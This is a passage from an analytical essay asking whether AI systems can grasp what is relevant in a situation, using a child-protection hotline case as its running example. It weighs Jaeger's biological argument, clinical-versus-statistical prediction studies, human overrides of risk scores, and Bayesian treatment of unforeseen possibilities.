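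This description of skill is convincing, and it need not exclude machines. Dreyfus looked for an account compatible with physics, and he favoured the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model, in which past experience shapes patterns of brain activity that sort situations by the response they call for. He criticised the robots of his time for responding only to fixed features of their surroundings, whereas people respond to what those features mean in the situation.

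His emphasis on the body combines the claim that what matters in human situations depends on human needs with the claim that a system must have such needs itself to recognise them. The first is plainly true of a hungry six-year-old, but the second doesn't follow from it. The worker knows the boy's flat only through words on a telephone and in a file. She does know what hunger feels like, which probably helps. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of text by people who also know, and whether that is a good enough substitute is an empirical question.

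### How a language model weighs context

Dennett's robots and Minsky's programs stored their knowledge as separate statements and had to retrieve the right ones. A language model stores its knowledge in its weights, and it uses a learned calculation called attention to combine the words in front of it. For each word *i*, the model computes a list of numbers *q*ᵢ, which works as a query, and for each word *j* a list *k*ⱼ, which works as a label. The weight that word *j* gets in updating the model's representation of word *i* is

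*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of each list and the sum runs over all the words *m* that the model can use at that point. Suppose the model is processing "alone", and the scores inside the brackets are 3 for "neighbour", 1 for "overnight" and 0 for "jumper". The weights come to about 84, 11 and 4 percent. In a different sentence the same words would get different weights, and nobody has to write a rule about neighbours.

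The model repeats this calculation many times, in many layers, so no single set of weights amounts to a judgement of relevance. Each time, it compares every word with all the words before it, without ruling any out beforehand. For a text of 100,000 words, that means about five billion pairs per calculation. Computers can do this quickly enough, but doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of pairs, so the approach doesn't extend to a whole archive.

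None of this explains how people tell what is relevant. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" respond to what is relevant in context. Engineers can build a system that responds this way without being able to explain how it does so. Dennett used the term "cognitive wheel" for a design that works but resembles nothing in biology. Just as a cart moves without legs, a system might pick out the relevant facts about the boy without doing it the way the worker does.

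### Jaeger's argument from life

The most ambitious recent case against machines starts from biology. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, compares algorithms with organisms, and Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, turn the comparison into a theory. "Relevance realisation" is their term for picking out what matters in a situation. Their argument goes roughly like this:

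1. A living thing continually makes and repairs its own parts, so it has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to stay alive.
2. Nothing is relevant to a system that has no goals of its own.
3. Living things inhabit a large world, where most problems are ill-defined, and they must frame a problem before they can solve it.
4. An algorithm inhabits a small world, where someone else has already defined every problem.
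5. So an algorithm never faces the problem of relevance, and cannot solve it.

Chess is a small world, in which the rules fix the starting position, the legal moves and what counts as winning. Outside such games, nobody has listed the features that might matter. Even a bacterium has to cope with this, which it does by swimming towards food and away from poison. Jaeger and colleagues use a regress to argue that no algorithm could pick out the relevant features. An algorithm needs a defined space to search for them, but defining that space already means picking out what is relevant.

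Jaeger means the argument to hold in principle for anything that runs on an ordinary digital computer, whatever its size or training data, and says that a robot body would make no difference.

Step 1 needs some care, because many things keep themselves going. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which also looks for the roots of agency in living organisation, warns that stability alone is too permissive a test. Jaeger and colleagues agree that candle flames and hurricanes do not qualify, since they do not make their own parts. If we accept that distinction, the argument depends on steps 2 and 4.

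### Whether a language model's world is small

Step 4 is true of a language model's input format, because its developers have fixed the set of word fragments it can process. But the alphabet is fixed too, and this has not limited what people can write about. Suppose a supervisor types, "Something's off with this family, can you look into it?" Nobody has defined the problem. She has not said what would count as an answer or which records to open, and she may not know herself.

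Jaeger replies that the model still has one well-defined task, which is to complete text in line with correlations in its training data. This describes how developers begin to train a model, but a well-defined training task does not make the supervisor's problem well-defined. The worker's eyes also have a fixed set of receptors and send her brain only nerve impulses. Jaeger would say that her body grew those eyes, while engineers gave the computer its inputs. This difference in origin is real, but it does not show that the computer's inputs can carry less information.

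He also says that an algorithm has access to its whole world. That is false of an agent that has to look things up. It does not have the contents of the family's file until it opens the file, and there may be a second one under the mother's maiden name that it has not found.

The regress is no more of an obstacle to machines than to bacteria. As Jaeger says, bacteria have evolved mechanisms that distinguish nutrients from toxins. These mechanisms simply respond, without the bacterium first defining a search space in which to look for food. Training might stop the regress in a network in much the same way, by shaping it to respond to some features and not others.

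Jaeger and colleagues also appeal to the mathematician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. They suggest that if mathematics cannot be completely formalised, it is no surprise that the world cannot be either. But this is an analogy, and Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, point out that nobody has proved undecidability in nature, only in mathematical models that assume some form of infinity. Jaeger and colleagues' reasoning does support the claim that no limited being could write a universal formal theory of relevance, but a program may not need one, just as it doesn't need a written moral code.

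Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands are themselves open to the idea that minds do things no algorithm does. They treat whether a process is a computation and whether a computation can model it as separate questions. The Watt governor, a mechanical regulator for steam engines, runs no program, yet engineers can model it on a computer. The worker's noticing may also not be a computation, but a computer might still model it well enough to pick out the same things. Jaeger and colleagues allow for such imitation but deny that it could ever be complete.

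Another reply, made in a review of *Naturalizing relevance realization*, is that Jaeger and colleagues consider only standard computers, whereas life may be "hypercomputational", meaning that it computes things no standard computer can. If so, relevance realisation would count as computation in a broad sense, but Jaeger and colleagues' argument would still apply to today's AI systems, which all run on standard computers.

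### Goals that come from someone else

According to Jaeger and colleagues, whether a feature is relevant depends on an organism's goals and on how the situation helps or hinders them. That definition doesn't require the goals to originate inside the system. An accountant appointed by a court to look for fraud can tell which invoices are suspicious, even though the court chose the goal. Similarly, the hotline worker adopted the goal of protecting children when she took the job. She can't work out whether to send an investigator by considering her own survival, which on Jaeger's account is the original goal of every organism.

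Jaeger could answer that she has made the goal her own, which only a living thing can do. She may well care about the boy in a way no machine does. But the agency needs to know what is relevant to the boy's safety, and his safety depends on the same facts whoever looks for them.

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether its standards of success come from itself. They think language models fail on both counts, because a model learns by imitating human text and needs outside signals to tell whether an output is good. This seems too strict on the first count, since people also use outside signals to evaluate what they do. A coding agent that runs its program, sees it crash and corrects the mistake is evaluating its own work, as a cook does by tasting the soup.

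On a more radical view, all computing depends on human purposes. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) adopts this idea from the computer scientist Terry Winograd and his co-author Fernando Flores, who hold that it is incoherent to speak of a computational system apart from purposeful human activity. Even if they are right, a calculator gives correct sums whether or not it would count as computing in a universe without people. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that language models easily count as agents on computational theories but hardly at all on theories that require a body. An organisation can similarly check which facts a model picks out without deciding whether the model is an agent.

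### What could count against the thesis

Jaeger calls what AI systems do "algorithmic mimicry", but accepts that they may outperform people at particular cognitive tasks. If every success counts as mimicry, no success could be evidence against his view. The same would be true if judgement were defined so that only humans could have it. But the argument for having a human answer the hotline depends on a claim about what machines can do.

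He also claims that algorithms "cannot compete with us" at tasks that require common sense in a real situation, coping with ambiguous or misleading information, setting intrinsic goals or changing one's frame of reference. These claims can be tested, at least where people can check the outcome of the task. If an algorithm does as well as people at such a task, calling its performance mimicry does not make the claim true.

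*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) tests language models on the frame problem by rewriting it as a prompt. But philosophers have been discussing Dennett's bomb example since 1984, so the answer may be in a model's training data. A fairer test would place the important facts among other material without marking them as important.

### From a theory of relevance to a working method

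In *Realize What Matters*, Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) based such a system on the theory of relevance realisation, which the psychologist John Vervaeke, one of Jaeger's co-authors in 2024, had set out with colleagues in 2012. The method, R3CON, uses two ideas from the theory, that relevance depends on the task and that it changes as one learns more. It is for answering questions about collections of documents too long for a model to read at once.

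They illustrate it with Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, which consists of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings, and ask how many people Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there. A newspaper reports an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's helm. The report is of little use on its own, but the captain's log ends with his plan to tie his hands to the wheel, so the corpse must be his. Other accounts connect the ship's "tall, thin man" with Dracula.

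R3CON handles this by reading everything twice. In round *i*, a language model writes a summary *R* of what each document *D*ₖ contributes to the task *T*, using the previous round's summaries of all the other documents:

*R*ₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ = *f*(*T*, *D*ₖ, all *R*ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ with *j* ≠ *k*).

When the model summarizes a document again, it does not see its earlier summary, so that a first impression cannot mislead it. Its first summary of the log had the captain alive at the last entry, but its second recorded his death. The model then designs a structure for the information, such as a table of deaths with causes and evidence, fills it in from the documents, and writes code to explore it.

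R3CON found all 13 victims, while the nine methods that Theologitis and colleagues compared it with missed the deaths on the ship. *Dracula* is famous and the model may have been trained on it, so the two benchmarks are better evidence. R3CON beat the best rival by 19.88 percentage points on CorpusQA, whose questions each draw on hundreds of documents, and by 8.42 on Loong, which also requires comparing and connecting evidence across documents. Another language model graded the answers. R3CON with a fairly small model also beat Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on CorpusQA at less than a third of the cost, although Claude Code was using the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.

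The small model has 35 billion weights, but a trained component selects only about 3 billion of them for use at each step. Dennett had asked for a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows". The model fits that description only loosely, because the component selects blocks of weights rather than facts. But it shows that a system can leave out most of what it has learned without checking each item.

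These results are evidence against step 5, because an ordinary computer program found relevant facts that nobody had marked as relevant, and reassessed them as it got more information. The other methods' failures also suggest that missing what is relevant is often a design fault that engineers can correct. The results do not prove that Vervaeke's theory describes human thinking, since a method can work for reasons other than the ones that inspired it.

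### Jaeger's list in late 2026

In 2023 Jaeger listed seven abilities that make up general intelligence. He thought reasoning and problem solving could be formalised, and learning only in part. The other four were common sense, coping with ambiguity, creating new representations and setting one's own goals. He saw very little progress on these in seventy years and no realistic prospect of more soon.

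Common sense is a doubtful way to distinguish people from AI systems, because it is no longer an ability that only people have. For years a standard test of it was the Winograd schema, named after Terry Winograd. In "The jug would not fit under the tap because it was too tall", "it" means the jug, but if we change "tall" to "low", it means the tap. Language models mastered such sentences years ago. They still make silly mistakes, which is a reason to test them on the job in question.

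Jaeger wrote that there are no double entendres in a purely syntactic construct, yet a language model can explain a pun. If the teacher says the boy was "on his own last night", it can ask whether she means that no adult was there or only that his brother was away. As for new representations, R3CON's model designs a different structure for each task. Jaeger could reply that these structures are all arrangements of existing data types and so stay inside the machine's small world, but a new diagram on paper is also an arrangement of ordinary lines.

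Jaeger's claim holds up best for setting goals. An AI agent in late 2026 routinely sets itself intermediate goals. Asked to find out who was with the boy, it may decide to look for a grandmother's address, and try the school's emergency contacts when that fails. The overall aim still comes from the person who asked. This matters most when the aim is bad. If a manager tells the worker to close every call within three minutes, she may decide that the boy is more important than the target. A language model can also object to an instruction, because its developers have trained it to give weight to other things. Jaeger would say that those values, like the aim, came from outside the model. Many of the worker's values also came from outside, from her parents and her training, but on his view she differs from the model because she was alive before she had any of them.

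## Facts about the case that the algorithm does not have

People who say that an algorithm lacks context often mean that the person deciding knows a fact about the case that nobody gave the algorithm. This is a much simpler problem than the frame problem. Researchers have studied this advantage for decades by comparing people with formulas and by checking what happens when people overrule the formulas.

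### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. Psychologists use the term "broken-leg cue" for a rare, decisive fact about one case that a formula does not take into account.

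The formula goes wrong because it lacks an input. A friend who had not heard about the accident would make the same mistake, and adding a suitable input for broken legs would fix the formula. The example therefore doesn't show a limit of algorithms in general.

Adding a column for broken legs is hard because developers fit a formula's weights to past cases, and they can't estimate this weight with any confidence if only two men in 10,000 had a broken leg. They would also need columns for burst pipes, bereavements and everything else that might keep a man at home. With a language model, someone can type "he broke his leg this morning" instead of adding a column.

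*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, a 2025 paper on what people and AI models can add to each other, mentions physicians who know things that structured health records do not capture. Some of these facts are merely unrecorded, and the physician could type them in if she realised that they mattered. Others are harder to supply because they are private or difficult to put into words. A mother may tell a social worker about a violent partner only if it stays out of the file. A nurse may see that a patient is getting worse but be unable to say what has changed, although a camera might record what she sees. How long people keep these advantages depends on trust, privacy law and the use of cameras as well as on progress in AI.

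### When overriding helps

Knowing something extra does not guarantee a better decision. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 800 of them right, and a reviewer then reverses 100. Each time she reverses a wrong decision she makes it right, and each time she reverses a right one she makes it wrong. If 30 of the 100 were errors, the number of correct decisions falls to 800 + 30 − 70 = 760. If 70 were errors, it rises to 800 + 70 − 30 = 840. In general, if she overrides *n* decisions and *k* of them were wrong, the number of correct decisions changes by

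*k* − (*n* − *k*) = 2*k* − *n*.

Overriding the system helps only if it was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases.

That condition is hard to meet. The system in the example is wrong 20 percent of the time, so a reviewer who overrode 100 cases at random would correct about 20 errors. A reviewer who corrects 30 does better than chance but still makes the results worse, because she also overrides 70 cases the system had right. If the system were wrong only 5 percent of the time, the cases she overrode would need an error rate more than ten times the system's overall rate. A reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore start doing harm as the system improves.

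The rule also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. In child protection, leaving a child in danger is usually worse than making a needless visit. If it is five times as bad, and the child is in danger with probability *p*, then staying away has an expected harm of 5*p* and visiting has an expected harm of 1 − *p*, so a visit is better whenever *p* is above 1/6. A reviewer who ordered 100 visits that the system had advised against would do more good than harm even if only 30 of the children were in danger, because 30 × 5 is more than 70. But to justify cancelling visits, she would have to find cases where the system's advice to visit was wrong more than five times out of six.

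A person can also know something relevant that doesn't change the best decision. If the worker's information raises the estimated chance of danger from 5 to 12 percent, her estimate is better than the system's, but it is below the 1/6 threshold, so the best decision is still not to visit. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that a person's information improves decisions only if it can move the estimate across such a threshold.

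The researchers tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using an image classifier and five radiologists who each looked for five conditions, which gave 25 pairs of a radiologist and a condition. When a false alarm and a miss counted as equally bad, the radiologists' opinions could improve some decisions in all 25 pairs. When a false alarm counted as five times as bad as a miss, the researchers estimated that the same opinions could not change the best decision on any image in 18 of the pairs.

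### People who knew more than the formula

In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude score and the student's high-school record. The counsellors had these and also personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

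Sarbin's result turned out to be typical. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covers 136 studies with 617 comparisons between human judgement and a mechanical method, on questions from medical diagnosis to parole violations and bankruptcy. The mechanical method was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two were about equal in another 64, and people were more accurate in 8. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) gives the full analysis and puts the average advantage of mechanical methods at about 10 percent.

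In most of these studies, people had all the information in the formula, plus extra facts that no study gave the formula. If broken-leg cues were common and people used them well, people should have beaten the formula in far more than 8 of the 136 studies. Grove and Meehl also found that experience made little or no difference.

Many of the formulas only added up a few numbers, so these results are outdated as a comparison with AI, though less so as evidence about people. But they mostly compare a person with a formula, and don't settle whether someone who sees the formula's answer can improve on it by occasionally overriding it.

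### Judges who override a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied how judges overrode algorithmic recommendations in the bail courts of a large American city. Judges saw a points-based risk score with a recommendation to release or detain the defendant, and could override it for any reason. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the 62 judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain. The law allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, so the researchers could measure their decisions against a single goal.

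Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the city assigned judges to cases roughly at random within each shift, so the researchers could compare lenient and strict judges and estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone below a given score. They then compared each judge's results with the estimated results of releasing the same share of defendants by score alone.

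On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random. About 90 percent did worse than the score when they overrode it, and the other 10 percent did better, but the researchers could not reliably tell which group a particular judge belonged to.

Good and bad judges used the facts in the score in much the same way but differed in how they used other facts. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. After they heard the case of someone else arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points, according to a chart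 in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

Extra information helped the minority of judges who could tell which details mattered. Judges in this court usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted under five minutes. Judges who questioned defendants at length might do better. Much of what the good judges used was in writing, or could have been, so a later system could use it too.

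### Social workers and the missing history

The Allegheny workers who saw scores distorted by a software fault did better than most of the bail judges. In the 11,802 referrals that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, workers investigated 66 percent of the families that the software marked for investigation by default, but only 57 percent of those it marked only because of the fault.

They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30 percent of the rest. These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Investigators accepted for services more than half of the families they visited whose scores were understated, compared with 15 percent of the others they visited in that range.

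The fault had replaced some facts about a family's past with zeros, but the workers could still look up the real figures. They also had the caller's account, and they had learned to do the job before the score existed. A software repair would remove part of their advantage over the faulty score. They still investigated most of the wrongly marked families, though the calls may have justified some of those visits.

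The Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills is the best evidence for combining a score with human knowledge. For a random share of the trial's 4,681 reports, teams of about five workers could consult a score based on the family's past records. The teams also knew what the caller had just alleged, which the score did not include. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 percent among children whose teams had the score, even though the teams investigated the same overall share of families. Notes from their discussions suggest that teams with the score no longer had to search through old records and could concentrate on what had changed.

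Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score also did better than the score alone would have. This estimate comes from modelling, because the agency could not use the score alone to decide for a third group of families. It does not apply to a language model, which could also read the caller's account.

### Combining people with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23.

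Combining people with the AI beat either alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. People made the final decision in more than 95 percent of these systems. Showing them the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

One group of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent, so people changed more of the AI's right answers to wrong ones than they corrected. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time and the two together 90 percent. People must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every hundred birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good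 at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

Those experiments used AI systems that are now old. If the pattern still holds, people who make the final decision will lower accuracy in more tasks as AI overtakes them, unless they have information the AI lacks. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the gain depends on how much the person's information overlaps with the AI's and how well the person combines the two. A worker who knows about three earlier reports, and then sees a high score based on the same reports, may count them twice.

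### Physicians with language models

Most of the recent trials with language models are in medicine, and *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a second, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion, but the combination was again not clearly better than the AI alone.

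In these trials, the physician and the model usually get the same written case, so the physician doesn't have the advantage of having met the patient. The trials do test whether physicians can tell good advice from bad. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) analysed 736 answers that physicians gave first alone and then with a model's help. Physicians switched to the right answer 64.3 percent of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, and resisted the model's bad advice 64.6 percent of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

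Whether such a physician improves on the model depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs. Let *a* be the number of cases where only the model is right and *b* the number where only the physician is. The physician wrongly rejects the model's answer in 0.357*a* cases and rightly rejects it in 0.646*b*. Her overrides therefore help only if

0.646*b* > 0.357*a*,

which means that *b* has to be more than about 55 percent of *a*. If the model alone is right in 100 cases and the physician alone in 80, she adds about 16 correct answers. If she alone is right in only 40, she loses about 10. A better model makes *b* smaller, and the physician can then keep her place only by becoming more selective or by having facts that the model lacks.

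The physicians accepted more of the model's advice, both good and bad, when it came with a supporting citation. Their acceptance of good advice rose from 34 to 77 percent, and their resistance to bad advice fell from 92 to 35 percent.

Instead of overriding a language model, a person can tell it the missing fact and let it answer again. This is risky too, because people often supply their opinion along with the fact. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested eight models on 61 published medical cases, adding either expert or misleading reasoning from a clinician. When the models were given the clinician's reasoning, the share of simulations in which model and clinician had at least three possible diagnoses in common rose from 65.8 to 93.5 percent. With more computation for reasoning, the models repeated potentially fatal recommendations 83.5 percent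 less often. It may be safer to give a model only the fact that the man has broken his leg, without the conclusion that he will stay at home.

### Judging a person by their own case

Many people would object to a decision based on statistics even if it were more accurate. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist who writes about law and fairness, has defended human involvement on the grounds of individual justice. The argument goes like this:

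1. Justice requires judging a person by their own case, and not by generalising from other people.
2. A predictive system gives the same answer to everyone with the same recorded features, because of how earlier people with those features behaved.
3. So a predictive system cannot provide individual justice.
4. A human can consider the facts and reasons particular to the case.
5. So where individual justice matters, a human must judge.

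In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes similarly contrasts the law's careful evaluation of an individual with the knowledge about whole populations that predictive algorithms rely on. She thinks using such algorithms in court is incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice.

Human judgement also generalises from past cases. A regular filmgoer's broken leg helps us predict whether he will go to the cinema only because we know how broken legs affect people. Using that fact moves him from the group of regular filmgoers to the much smaller group of filmgoers with a broken leg. Similarly, a social worker who distrusts a mother's hesitation is relying on experience of other people who hesitated. In the 1940s the psychologist Gordon Allport objected that if 80 percent of a group of delinquents reoffend, it does not follow that this delinquent has an 80 percent chance of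 doing so, because he either will or won't. That is true, but a judge who doesn't know which still needs some basis for a decision, and most of the evidence she has is experience of other people.

If step 1 means never generalising, humans cannot satisfy it either. If it only means taking account of everything relevant about the person, it is a good objection to a score based on twenty columns of data. It is a much weaker objection to a language model that reads the whole file, because families with the same score almost always have different files.

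The argument is stronger where the decision is not a prediction. Punishment should depend on what someone did, so adding a year to a man's sentence because people from his neighbourhood often reoffend would be unjust even if the forecast were accurate. But this is an objection to a kind of reason, and a human judge who added the year on those grounds would wrong him just as much. The bail judges who became stricter after hearing about someone else's crime were not judging defendants by their own cases either.

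Individual justice may also require a chance to explain. A mother who can speak to someone may mention that her sister was in the flat all night, which no record would show. Some laws give people a right to human review of certain automated decisions. How much an explanation helps to get the facts right depends on whether the listener can ask questions and change the decision. A clerk who has to enter the mother's answers in a fixed form can do neither.

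## Situations nobody foresaw

A worker can ask about a missing fact only if she has thought of the possibility that makes it matter. Suppose the boy comes to school hungry because he has been giving his breakfast to a stray dog behind his building. The hotline worker has considered neglect, lack of money and illness, but she doesn't think to ask about a dog. Many people think machines fail in situations like this and people do not.

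### Risk, uncertainty and unknown unknowns

An unknown unknown is a possibility that a decision maker has not thought of when she decides. The dog is an unknown unknown for the worker but not for the boy. It stops being one for her as soon as someone mentions it, because she already has the concepts she needs to think of it. A physician in 1700 could not have considered a virus, because nobody had the concept yet.

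Roy and Zeckhauser, in *The anatomy of ignorance*, use "ignorance" for situations in which people have not identified some of the possible outcomes. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as with a roll of two dice. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but not the probabilities, as with the stock market a year from now. The economist Frank Knight drew this line between risk and uncertainty in 1921. However, *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) applies his name to what Roy and Zeckhauser would call ignorance, in games whose rules can change without warning, so that a player does not know which games are possible.

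An event can be rare without being an unknown unknown. Rolling a double six five times in a row happens about once in 60 million attempts, but anyone can list it as a possible outcome and calculate its probability. A fire on the night the boy was alone would also have been unlikely, but fire is one of the reasons people object to leaving six-year-olds alone. The formula omits the broken leg that keeps a man from the cinema, but most of his friends would think of it if he didn't turn up.

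### A prior probability of zero

The in-principle argument about unforeseen situations uses Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after someone sees evidence *E*:

*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *H*) × *P*(*H*) / *P*(*E*).

*P*(*H*) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and *P*(*E* | *H*) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the worker gives neglect a prior of 0.5, lack of money 0.4 and illness 0.1. These add up to 1, which leaves 0 for the dog. The teacher then mentions that the boy has dog hair all over his jumper and keeps toast in his pocket. If each explanation on the list gives this evidence a likelihood of 0.001, and the dog gives it 0.9, the new probability of the dog is

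0.9 × 0 / 0.001 = 0.

The other three probabilities do not change either, because the evidence is equally unlikely under each of them. The argument against machines then goes like this:

1. A machine reasons with a list of possibilities that its designers or its training fixed in advance.
2. Any possibility off the list has a prior of zero.
3. By Bayes' rule, a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.
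4. So a machine can never come to believe a possibility off its list.
5. A human can.
6. So a human must decide wherever something unforeseen might happen.

An obvious repair is to add "something else" to the list. The philosopher Abner Shimony introduced this "catch-all" hypothesis, according to *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*. Suppose the worker gives it a prior of 5 percent and scales the others down. To update it, she needs to know how likely the dog hair and toast would be if the explanation were something else. If she picks 0.001, the catch-all stays at 5 percent, but if she picks 0.1, it rises to 84 percent. She has no good way to choose, because the right figure is an average over explanations she has not thought of.

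She could estimate the figure from the likeliest alternatives that come to mind when she tries harder, such as bullying or bad sleep. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, examine this kind of shortcut. It can go badly wrong. Suppose those alternatives make up 98 percent of "something else" and also give the evidence a likelihood of 0.001, while the dog makes up the other 2 percent. The correct likelihood is

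0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.9 ≈ 0.019,

which is nineteen times her estimate and would raise the catch-all from 5 to 50 percent. An idea with a tiny prior can matter a great deal if it explains the evidence much better than its rivals do.

A high probability for "something else" would give the worker a reason to keep asking questions, though not a reason to look for a dog. Machines can get this sort of warning too. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) proves that a program can detect when its observations have ruled out every hypothesis it has. The result covers processes whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, so it is more useful for a long series of measurements than for one strange telephone call.

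### Who can extend the list

Steps 2 and 3 also apply to people. A worker who thinks of three explanations and only weighs those will never believe the explanation involving the dog either. People escape this limit because they sometimes come up with a new hypothesis, which is different from weighing evidence.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, give a rule for adding a new hypothesis. When someone suggests the dog, its probability comes out of the catch-all, and the older hypotheses keep their proportions, so neglect is still 1.25 times as probable as lack of money. A computer can follow this rule as easily as a person can. But the rule applies only after someone has suggested the hypothesis, so it doesn't settle whether a machine could have suggested it.

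The argument therefore depends on steps 1 and 5. Step 1 is true of the Allegheny score, which cannot show that the boy is feeding a dog, but not of every possible program. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a prior that gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer program can express, with less for longer programs. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but the idea shows that a formal reasoner need not start from a short list.

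A language model doesn't start from a list of explanations. It gives every possible next piece of text a probability above zero, so it could in theory produce any sentence. That doesn't make it inventive, because a probability of one in a trillion is effectively zero, and the probability of writing a sentence is not a degree of belief in it. Still, Bayes' rule doesn't stop a model from suggesting a dog, and a current model that reads about the dog hair and the toast very probably will. Asking a question that brings out those clues would be a harder test.

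### Outside the training data

A more modest argument against machines is that systems that learn from data fail when a situation is unlike that data. Samothrakis and colleagues illustrate this by having two standard methods continue a simple pattern across a wide gap in the data. A small neural network had a mean squared error of about 0.01 where it had seen examples and 0.29 inside the gap. For the other method, based on decision trees, the errors were 0.01 and 0.42. They suggest that a person would fill in the pattern easily.

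The paper also mentions that symbolic regression, in which a computer searches for a formula that fits the data, would have succeeded. It becomes too slow with many inputs, but its success on the simple pattern shows that the failure was specific to those two methods and not true of algorithms in general.

Their other argument is that the real world is open, meaning that some events have no statistical relationship to anything before them. But if an event had nothing in common with the past, human experience would be useless too. People cope with new situations because they notice a resemblance to something familiar. The worker has never had a call about this boy and this dog, but she knows that children get attached to animals and keep secrets. The important question is how distant a resemblance a person or a machine can use, and it is an empirical one.

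### Prediction and judgement in economics

Economists have offered a different reason to keep people involved. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, divide a decision into prediction and judgement. When a bank decides whether to approve a card payment, prediction supplies the probability that the payment is fraudulent. Judgement, in their narrow sense, means working out how bad it would be to turn away an honest customer or to pay a thief. If the possible states of the world are *θ* and the bank has seen a signal *s*, it should choose the action *x* with the highest value of

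Σ *u*(*x*, *θ*) *P*(*θ* | *s*),

where the sum runs over all the states. Prediction supplies the probabilities *P* and judgement supplies the payoffs *u*.

*Prediction Machines* (2018), a book by three economists, argues that only humans provide judgement, because only humans can express how much they value the results of different actions. It also argues that prediction machines fail at unknown unknowns. Together, these claims may seem to imply that the machine should handle ordinary cases and a person should take over when something unforeseen happens.

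But judgement in this sense does not help with the unforeseen. The sum includes only states that someone has listed, and a state has to be on the list before anyone can predict or judge it. Until the worker thinks of the dog, she cannot say how probable it is or how bad it would be to overlook it.

In their 2019 model, Agrawal and his co-authors also assumed, rather than showed, that only humans can judge. They said so in a footnote and defended the assumption with an empirical claim about the systems of the time, that an AI had "no current way" to work out what people value, beyond some rudimentary experiments.

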